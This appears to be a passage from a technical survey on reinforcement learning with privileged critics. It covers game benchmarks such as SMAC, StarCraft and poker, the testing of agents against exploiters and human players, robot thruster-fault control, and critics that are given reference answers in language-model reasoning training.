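Some popular test games barely require a player to observe anything. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small battle scenarios in which each unit is a separate agent with a limited view, and the team fights the game's built-in AI. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies whose only inputs were the time step and a number identifying the unit. Such a policy can learn only a fixed sequence of moves. On some scenarios it did as well as a policy with normal inputs, and on several others it still won often. At least one of their two training methods produced a good policy of this kind in all but four scenarios. Each scenario always started with the same units in the same formation, so one good plan kept working.

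These policies still trained with the full state, as the normal ones did, so the training signal could teach a winning sequence without assigning any value to information. The scouting game from earlier would have the same defect if the opponent always built aircraft, because there would be nothing to scout for and even a state-only critic would pass.

SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, randomises each team's units and starting positions and gives each type of unit its real sight range. The policy that saw only a clock failed on every map. But MAPPO, whose critic receives the central state, and IPPO, whose critic doesn't, performed almost identically, so even this game may be a weak test of hidden critic inputs. Its agents have to react to what they see, but that doesn't mean they have to find out what is hidden. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version in which, at its strictest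 setting, only the first unit to spot an enemy can ever see it. Teams struggled to reach modest win rates under that restriction, but came close to solving some of the maps without it.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without memory in 37 cooperative scenarios. Memory gave a statistically significant advantage in only 16 of them, although the trained policies' actions depended on their histories in all 37. A policy's use of memory therefore doesn't prove that the game requires it. Finding no advantage doesn't prove that memory is unnecessary either. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own, yet the two algorithms tested didn't play significantly better with memory.

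A developer can screen a game by training four policies: one with only a clock, one with only the current observation, one with the full history, and one that also receives the hidden state. The game is suitable if each policy does clearly better than the one before. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) similarly choose tasks where extra information about the state improves results, leaving a gap that better memory could close.

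### 1. Swap the hidden inputs

The swap should cover a whole game, because a policy with an LSTM may have stored a hidden card ten moves ago, and changing the card now would not reveal that. The developer should replay the recorded game from the first move with a different hidden hand that produces the same observations, then compare the policy's probabilities at every turn. The policy fails the test if any of them differ by more than rounding error.

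The replay has to run through the same software as real games, because hidden information can reach the policy indirectly. SMAC, for example, gives each agent a list of the actions it can currently take, and the list includes an attack only if the target is in range. Ellis and colleagues found that, in their harder version of SMAC, hiding enemies from most of the team hardly changed the results until they removed this list.

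A statistical test for leaks is less reliable than swapping the inputs, which needs no estimate. Tessera and colleagues estimated how much one agent's history helps to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history predicts. The true value is zero for a policy that acts only on its own history. Their estimate exceeded its chance level in 26 of the 37 scenarios, although every agent acted separately, probably because the estimates rest on limited samples and compressed histories.

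### 2. Train with and without them

The two agents should differ only in whether the critic receives the opponent's hidden information. Removing the inputs for that information also shrinks the network, so a better control keeps them but fills them with the opponent's information from an unrelated game. If the reward also uses hidden information, testing its effect takes a separate pair of runs, as in PerfectDou's four-way comparison.

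Tessera and colleagues trained each method ten times and paired the runs that shared a random seed. They compared the pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favour one method. A one-sided test needs at least five pairs to reach significance at the usual 5% level. If the methods were equally good, all the pairs would favour the informed critic about 3% of the time with five pairs and about 6% of the time with four.

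"Equal compute" can mean equal games or equal hardware time, and the two differ when one method has a larger critic. Fan and Farina gave every method 2,000 rounds of 2,048 games, while Tencent's Honor of Kings ablations used equal time and hardware. Reporting both measures takes no extra work.

If an agent trained with hidden information leads early in training but finishes behind one trained without it, the hidden information may have distorted its policy. In Baisero and Amato's navigation tasks, some agents with state-only critics learned a task and then collapsed. Developers should therefore compare whole learning curves and train both agents until they stop improving.

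Faster learning can also hide a distortion, because after equal training the informed agent may be stronger at everything, including scouting. It helps to compare saved versions of the two agents that are equally strong head to head. If the informed version scouts less or is easier to exploit, the hidden inputs have probably changed its style of play.

### 3. Compare one state under two histories

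Suppose a StarCraft player sends a scout to the enemy base in two games. In the first, the enemy shoots it down just after it sees an airfield, and in the second, just before. The map is the same afterwards, but the player knows about the airfield only in the first game. The developer can build both games by saving the game once and loading either version of the policy's memory. Playing each version 1,000 times gives its win rate to within about three percentage points, which the developer can compare with the critic's forecasts.

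If the win rates differ but the forecasts don't, the critic is ignoring the player's history, as the state-only critic did in Heaven-Hell.

If the win rates are the same, the policy gained nothing from what it observed. The critic's equal forecasts are then correct, and the fault may lie in the policy or its memory. Huang and colleagues found signs of a memory problem in their rebuild of AlphaStar. The rebuilt agent played 150 games against each of four opponents with different strategies, and its LSTM state showed no clear separation between the opponents. The encoding from ROA-Star's opponent model separated the four by the sixth minute.

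### 4. Measure scouting and concealment

Huang and colleagues measured scouting by the average time between the opponent starting a building and the agent discovering it, over 2,000 games between two versions of their AlphaStar rebuild. The version with the opponent model and the scouting bonus found new buildings much sooner.

Discovering hidden information helps an agent only if it responds to what it finds. Huang and colleagues also tested the agent with and without the additions against four opponents that each followed one fixed strategy. Against an attack built around Stalkers, a ranged ground unit, the additions raised the win rate from 22% to 52%. Against the other three strategies, they raised it by 6 to 10 percentage points.

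Nobody knows the right amount of scouting in StarCraft, so a low rate isn't a failure by itself. One way to test whether an agent scouts too little is to override it in half of its games and send a scout at a set time. If forced scouting raises the win rate, training undervalued scouting. In the scouting game, for example, a policy that had stopped scouting would go from 0.5 to 0.9. If the win rate doesn't change, the result is inconclusive, because an agent that never scouts may not have learned to use the information.

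Small poker games allow an exact check on bluffing. In an equilibrium of Kuhn's game, the first player bets the King three times as often as the Jack. An agent that often bets the King and never the Jack fails this check, since an opponent with the Queen can fold to every bet. In larger games, the developer can train a network to predict the agent's unseen units from what its opponent has observed. If the predictions are more accurate for the agent trained with the informed critic than for its twin, that agent's play reveals more hidden information.

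Rewards for gathering information can make these measurements hard to interpret. The Honor of Kings agent is rewarded for exposing invisible enemies and ROA-Star for scouting, so their scouting rates are weak evidence about their critics. AlphaStar has a similar problem, because its training kept it close to recorded human play, which includes scouting.

### 5. Train an opponent against the frozen agent

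Once the agent stops learning, beating it becomes an ordinary single-agent problem. The developer trains an "exploiter" only to beat this fixed policy. The exploiter's critic may receive all information, including what is hidden from players, but its policy should receive only what a player may see, because exploitability concerns legal counter-strategies.

In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an exploiter trained with PPO beat an IPPO agent 96% of the time from one side of a two-player game and 91% from the other. If there were no draws, that is an exploitability of at least 0.87, where 1 is the worst possible. Training against a varied pool of opponents made agents more robust, but the exploiter still won more than half its games against each of them. IPPO's critic receives no hidden information, so a successful exploiter alone doesn't show that hidden information caused an agent's weakness.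 A better test compares the exploitability of agents trained with and without the hidden inputs, using exploiters with the same training budget.

The results also depend on when the developer freezes the agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a three-player version, exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a copy trained for 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against later copies.

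A learned exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) points out. If one fails, a better one might still succeed, so the failure is weak evidence of safety. That project trained three exploiters with different algorithms until further training changed their results by less than 1%, and reported the best. The other two each got at least 94% of the best result. All three could still have missed the same strategy, so it is worth first testing the exploiter on a game whose exact exploitability Rudolph and colleagues can compute.

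This uncertainty affects how to interpret AlphaStar's results. Its training included "main exploiters", agents that played only against the main agents and did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline in their rebuild of AlphaStar and concluded that the exploiters had lost the ability to find weaknesses. When they gave exploiters particular strategies to pursue, the main agent continued to face opponents about as strong as itself.

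Their other results support the second reading. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games on average against the agents from both projects, but only 1% against its hardest opponent. ROA-Star won 84.1% on average and 44% against its hardest opponent. The rebuilt AlphaStar trained for only ten days on much less hardware than DeepMind used, so the original was probably harder to exploit than the 1% result suggests.

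### 6. Play outsiders

The last test uses opponents from outside the training process. DeepMind built 17 validation agents around strategies its researchers had picked by hand, and the main agents improved against them throughout training. One strategy was a cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base. But testing against these agents evidently can't replace testing against people. Huang and colleagues report that top human players easily beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes in the games DeepMind released, and they attribute the losses to poor scouting.

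| Agent | Opponents | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Final | players on the public StarCraft II ladder | 30 per race | ratings of 6,275 (Protoss), 6,048 (Terran) and 5,835 (Zerg) |
| Honor of Kings agent | public players at about High King level, the top rank | 642,047 | won 97.7% |
| Honor of Kings agent | professional teams | 42 | won 95.2% |
| ROA-Star | three professional players | 20 each | 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10 |
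| ROA-Star | herO, ranked second in the world among Protoss players | 5 | won 3–2 |

AlphaStar's ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind used anonymous accounts so opponents couldn't study the agent, and it cut short an earlier round of testing because the anonymity had broken. Vinyals and colleagues say that blind testing doesn't directly measure how well the agent would resist exploitation under repeated play. The ratings are good evidence of strength against people meeting AlphaStar for the first time, but a player that can't scout well may still do fine against such opponents.

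The Honor of Kings test gave opponents more opportunity to find exploits. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the public could play repeatedly for five days in May 2020, with a title and in-game rewards for anyone who won. The agent lost 14,767 matches. A reliable exploit could still exist without noticeably lowering the overall win rate, because 100 wins by a team that found one would be less than 0.02% of the matches. The professionals played weekly for ten weeks, and Tencent encouraged them to vary their strategies. They played only 42 matches, so the 95% interval for the agent's win rate against them runs from 83.8% to 99.4%.

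ROA-Star faced the most direct test of repeated play. Three professionals each played it ten times, then ten more times a week later, and could watch replays during the breaks. Two of them chose to be paid more for a win than for a loss. The agent led all three players at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could continually beat the agent, but the scores leave room for doubt. Two series ended 10–10 after the agent had been ahead, so those players must have won more than half of the remaining games. Longer series might have shown whether they kept improving.

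### The comparison that would isolate the critic

Every agent in the table combines several methods. AlphaStar trained on human games and against a league of opponents, and the Honor of Kings agent used hand-chosen rewards and a training curriculum. Huang and colleagues don't say what ROA-Star's critic received. Nobody has tested a version of any of these agents, trained the same way but without the critic's hidden inputs, against the same human players.

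DeepMind's StarCraft comparison changed only the critic's inputs, and the player won 82% of its games when the critic saw the opponent's information and 22% when it didn't. But those games were against ten familiar opponents. Fan and Farina's comparison of IPPO and MAPPO is a more direct test because it measured exploitability exactly, and it found little sign of distortion. However, its games last no more than about 20 moves, so information can't take hundreds of moves to become useful, as it can in StarCraft.

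A decisive experiment would use full self-play to train two agents that differ only in whether the value function sees the opponent's hidden information, with several runs of each. It would then freeze the agents and train exploiters against each with the same budget. The same people would then play long series against both agents without knowing which was which. Twenty games per player would be far too few, because telling a 50% win rate from a 60% one takes nearly 400 games against each agent.

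The training needn't be on AlphaStar's scale. Huang and colleagues ran each of their ablations for five days with one race on one map, using 64 graphics processors per agent. The test could use that setup without the scouting bonus, training agents that differ only in their critics' inputs. The games would still be long and involve scouting under fog of war.

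## The same design in robot control and language-model training

Robots and language models usually have no opponent, but training can still use information that the deployed policy lacks. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, and a set of math problems comes with the answers. Giving this information only to the critic shows how the design performs when no opponent is changing strategy.

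### A critic that skips the camera

Pinto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up, push and move a block. The policy received camera images with depth, and the critic received the simulator's state, a short list of numbers such as the coordinates of the block. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), relies on the critic more than the methods for games do. The policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities, and training shifts that action in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate:

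$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(o)}\; \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o)\right]$$

Here $o$ is the image. If the critic estimates that moving the gripper a centimetre further left would score higher, the policy learns to move it further left. The update contains no sampled result, so it has no equivalent of λ = 1, the setting at which a critic's errors cancel out. Any error in the slope of $Q$ directly affects the policy.

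Pinto and colleagues also varied the appearance of the simulated scene so that the policy would still work in the real one. The policy succeeded in all five trials on a real arm without any real-world training.

However, the tasks hid very little. Each image showed nearly the whole workspace, and Baisero and Amato call the images "high-dimensional representations of a compact state". The critic's extra input therefore usefully spared it from learning to interpret images, but the policy never had to gather missing information.

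*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) studies tasks where a real robot has to look for things. Its critics receive readings from extra sensors during training, and their advantage estimates determine how strongly the policy imitates each action in the data.

### Eight thrusters, four of them faulty

A thruster fault is a better example of a hidden state, because no single reading reveals it. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (August 2026), Castan and Olivarez-Mendez simulated a floating platform with eight thrusters and a spinning wheel that turns it. The platform starts within three metres of a target. An episode succeeds if the platform stays within 5 centimetres of the target for 50 steps in a row. The success rate is the share of 5,120 test episodes that succeed, averaged over three training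 runs.

The label $k$ is the number of faulty thrusters. When the policy commands a thrust $u$, a thruster delivers $s\,u + \delta$. A healthy thruster has $s = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. A weakened one has a random $s$ below 1, a dead one has $s = 0$, and one that is stuck open has a random $\delta$ above 0, so it keeps pushing when the policy switches it off. The critic received all 16 values of $s$ and $\delta$, while the policy received 15 numbers about the platform's position, heading and motion.

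| Policy, with four faulty thrusters | Critic receives the faults | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | no | 4.8% |
| No memory | yes | 66.4% |
| Small recurrent memory | no | 4.0% |
| Small recurrent memory | yes | 70.2% |
| Small recurrent memory, and the policy receives the faults too | yes | 82.4% |

The first two rows may overstate the critic's effect. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez say in one place that the 4.8% policy trained without faults, and in another that it trained with them. If it trained without them, part of the improvement comes from training on faults. The two recurrent policies in the next rows trained on the same faults but differ by 66 points, so the critic's input probably accounts for most of the gain.

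The likely reason is the same as in poker. An episode with four dead thrusters is much harder than one with none, so a low score may come from the faults or from bad steering. A critic without the faults as input can't separate these two causes, and the resulting noise can overwhelm the learning signal.

A policy without memory can't work out which thruster has failed, yet it succeeded two times in three, so it must have learned one way of flying that tolerates most combinations of faults. The results of a further test are consistent with this. When the faults began at step 100 of a 400-step episode, the success rate fell by 5.4 points without memory and by 5.5 points with it. Success on this task therefore depends much more on tolerating faults than on identifying them.

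No training signal can supply fault information during deployment, so diagnosis would still help. When four thrusters had the same type of fault, the recurrent policy trailed the policy that received the faults as input by 2.6 points if the thrusters were weak, 12.1 if they were stuck open and 27.9 if they were dead. All of these results come from simulation.

Outdated observations are another handicap that a better-informed critic only partly offsets. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) trained policies on observations up to 16 steps old, while the critic also received the current state. They scored each method from 0 to 1 for its performance across all the delays. The method with the informed critic had the best score of the six methods on four of the eight tasks, and it beat the otherwise identical method with an uninformed critic on six tasks. On the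 pendulum swing-up task, the informed critic raised the score from 0.18 to 0.63, but on several others both scores were close to zero. At the longest delay, the method with the informed critic also struggled to learn.

### Why a half-finished answer is hard to grade

Language models learn to reason by a similar process. The model receives, for example, a mathematics problem and writes a response one token, or word fragment, at a time. A checker then gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each token is a move, and the history is the problem plus everything written so far.

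The critic is usually a copy of the language model, modified to output a number. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privy to the Foil* that it has two hard tasks. It has to judge whether the partial response is heading toward a correct solution, which is close to solving the problem, and predict what this particular policy will write next.

Researchers can check a critic by restarting the model from the same partial response many times and counting the successes. By this measure, standard critics do badly:

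- In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026), the true chance of success often jumped from one reasoning step to the next while the critic's forecast barely moved.
- *TPPO* (2026) gives an example in which the true value dropped and the critic's forecast rose by 0.036. Critics also got worse at predicting the direction of such changes as training went on.
- *SPPO* (2026) plots forecasts for right and wrong responses to ten problems, and the two sets stay tangled together until the last few tokens.

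Many training programs have therefore dropped the critic. The common replacement, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. If one response in four is right, it gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the others get −0.25, before rescaling. Every token in a response gets the same credit, even those in a mistake that the model later corrected.

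### *Le Critique*: answers, solved grids and other attempts

In August 2026, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (*Le Critique*) tried to make the critic useful by giving it more input. They trained a model with four billion weights on three kinds of task.

| Task | What only the critic receives | Responses per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a mix of generated puzzles | the correct answer | 1 or 8 |
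| CodeIO, predicting a program's output or a possible input | the other three responses and their rewards | 4 |
| Sudoku, filling one cell per turn | the solved grid | 4 |

They compared this critic with an ordinary one and, where there was a group of responses, with the group average. The informed critic gave the highest reward in all four settings, averaged over two or three runs each. Its advantage over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku and smallest in Reasoning Gym with eight responses. An ordinary critic has to solve most of a half-filled Sudoku grid to know whether the last move was right, whereas the informed critic can check the move against the solution.

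The informed critic also had the higher explained variance on every task. This number is

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

where $R$ is the reward and $V$ the forecast. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a critic that always gives the same number. At λ = 1, $R - V$ is exactly the advantage estimate, so the explained variance measures how much noise the critic removes from the policy's updates.

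The comparison with the group average is less fair than the comparison between critics, because runs with a critic needed two more eight-processor machines each and Venkatraman and colleagues matched the methods only on the number of responses.

### πPPO: one right attempt and one wrong one

Liang and colleagues published a related method, πPPO, in September 2026. For each problem, the policy sees only the problem itself and writes eight responses, which a checker marks as correct or incorrect. To judge a partial response, the critic reads it alongside one correct and one incorrect attempt from the other seven, both labelled. If the other seven are all correct, it reads two of them, and if they are all wrong, it reads two of them plus the true answer.

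They trained two models, with four and eight billion weights, and tested them on five sets of competition mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| VAPO, PPO adapted to long responses | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| GRPO, no critic | 45.2% | 48.3% |
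| DAPO, a refined GRPO | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| πPPO | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| πPPO with a much smaller critic | 47.8% | 49.9% |

DAPO also generated about 70% more text during training than πPPO. The table gives no spread between training runs, so gaps of two points or less are hard to interpret. πPPO's lead disappeared outside mathematics. It scored 60.5% on science questions and 64.7% on general-knowledge questions, against 60.1% and 65.0% for GRPO.

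The small critics, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, had explained variances of 0.655 and 0.632, compared with 0.446 and 0.564 for ordinary PPO critics as large as the policies. The noise left in the advantage fell from about 55% of the variance in rewards to about 35% for the smaller model, and from about 44% to 37% for the larger one.

The most informative experiments removed parts of the critic's input. When the critic saw only the true answer, accuracy was 45.6% and 48.5%, little better than ordinary PPO for the larger model. Most of the gain also disappeared without the labels, or with two attempts of the same kind. A labelled pair shows the critic how this policy tends to go wrong on this problem, whereas the true answer shows only where the response should end up.

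Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that the benefit of giving the critic the answer also depends on the amount of data. With 40,300 problems, it sped up training and improved accuracy on a test competition. With 1,460 problems, it made test accuracy rise faster at first but start falling earlier, a sign that the policy was memorising. On open-ended tasks with a grading rubric, giving the critic the rubric improved its forecasts but not the policy.

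### Keeping the judged answer out of the critic's notes

All of this material must be independent of the token being judged, given the history, as in games. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, this condition excludes the response's own later tokens, its own reward, and any later feedback on it. *Hindsight Value Function for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Dynamic Environment* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the baseline is the realised result, so every advantage is $R - R = 0$ and the policy learns nothing.

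The value function can see the true answer because the problem fixes it before the model responds. It can also see other responses to the same problem because the model samples them separately. To keep its examples independent of the response being judged, πPPO removes that response from the pool before picking them. It also decides whether to add the true answer based only on the other seven responses.

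GRPO's average breaks the rule by including the response's own reward, but the effect is small. In the example with one right response in four, averaging only the other three rewards gives an advantage of 1 for the right response and −1/3 for each wrong one. GRPO's advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 are three-quarters of these, so the update has the same direction.

A less obvious leak occurs if the program trains the critic on a response's reward before using the critic to evaluate that response, because the forecast then depends on the result. Both methods avoid this by storing the forecasts before they update the critic.

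Both papers use λ = 1 in their main experiments, so even a bad critic doesn't bias the policy gradient. PPO's limit on the size of each update still changes the gradient somewhat, whatever the baseline. A lower λ may work better. In a side experiment on Reasoning Gym, Venkatraman and colleagues lowered λ to 0.999888, which leaves the first token of an 8,192-token response with about 40% of the final signal. Rewards rose with both kinds of critic.

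*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) goes much further by letting the critic's forecast replace the final reward, so the model doesn't have to finish every response. The critic receives an earlier successful solution when there is one. Because the critic's mistakes now affect the policy directly, the program uses its forecasts only on problems where it has been accurate enough. The method reached the same score with 25% fewer training steps.

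### What carries over to games

Giving the critic a fixed answer helps for a different reason than most of the gains in poker or StarCraft. The history includes the problem, and the problem determines the answer, so a perfect critic would make the same forecast with or without it. Qi and colleagues say that the answer only makes the forecast easier for a real network to learn. The same holds for other attempts at the problem. For a fixed policy, they can't change the chance that this partial response succeeds, although they do give the critic information about how good the current policy is. Liang and colleagues' theory allows for extra evidence that reduces the unavoidable part of the critic's error, but by this argument the evidence they use does not reduce it.

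In the Queen hand, by contrast, seeing the opponent's card changes the ideal forecast from −0.5 to either 0.5 or −1.5. Showing the critic this card makes its targets less noisy but the policy's updates noisier, as Lyu and colleagues proved. A reference answer doesn't add noise to the policy's updates, so the improvements in language models are a poor guide to how much a game-playing agent would gain.

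The thruster faults are closer to a hidden card, since two episodes with identical readings can have different faults and different prospects. But the faults are drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas an opponent who learns that the agent folds too often will start to bluff, which changes what each hidden card implies and what each move is worth. Louette and colleagues' drone chase is a little closer to a game against such an opponent, but its evader also picks from a fixed set of behaviours. Mathematics problems and thruster faults don't adapt to exploit weaknesses in the policy, so none of these experiments can measure exploitability.

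Other results should transfer. The rule about independent inputs is the same in both settings, and so is the need to record forecasts before training the critic. πPPO's use of small critics is consistent with TStarBot-X, whose critic was a small fraction of the size of AlphaStar's. Qi and colleagues saw overfitting on a small set of problems, so agents may also overfit in tests like DeepMind's, in which the agent met the same ten opponents throughout.

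The language-model result closest to scouting comes from *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), in which a model queries an unknown function and then describes what it does. Training on examples from a teacher that already knew the function made the model worse than the untrained version, because the examples were "too optimal" and taught it to make fewer queries. Rewards from a critic with access to the true function improved the model substantially, while rewards from a critic without that access did harm. The hidden information enters through the reward, as it does in ROA-Star's scouting bonus, so the result supports rewarding an agent for finding things out. It leaves open whether a better-informed baseline would also have taught the model to seek information.
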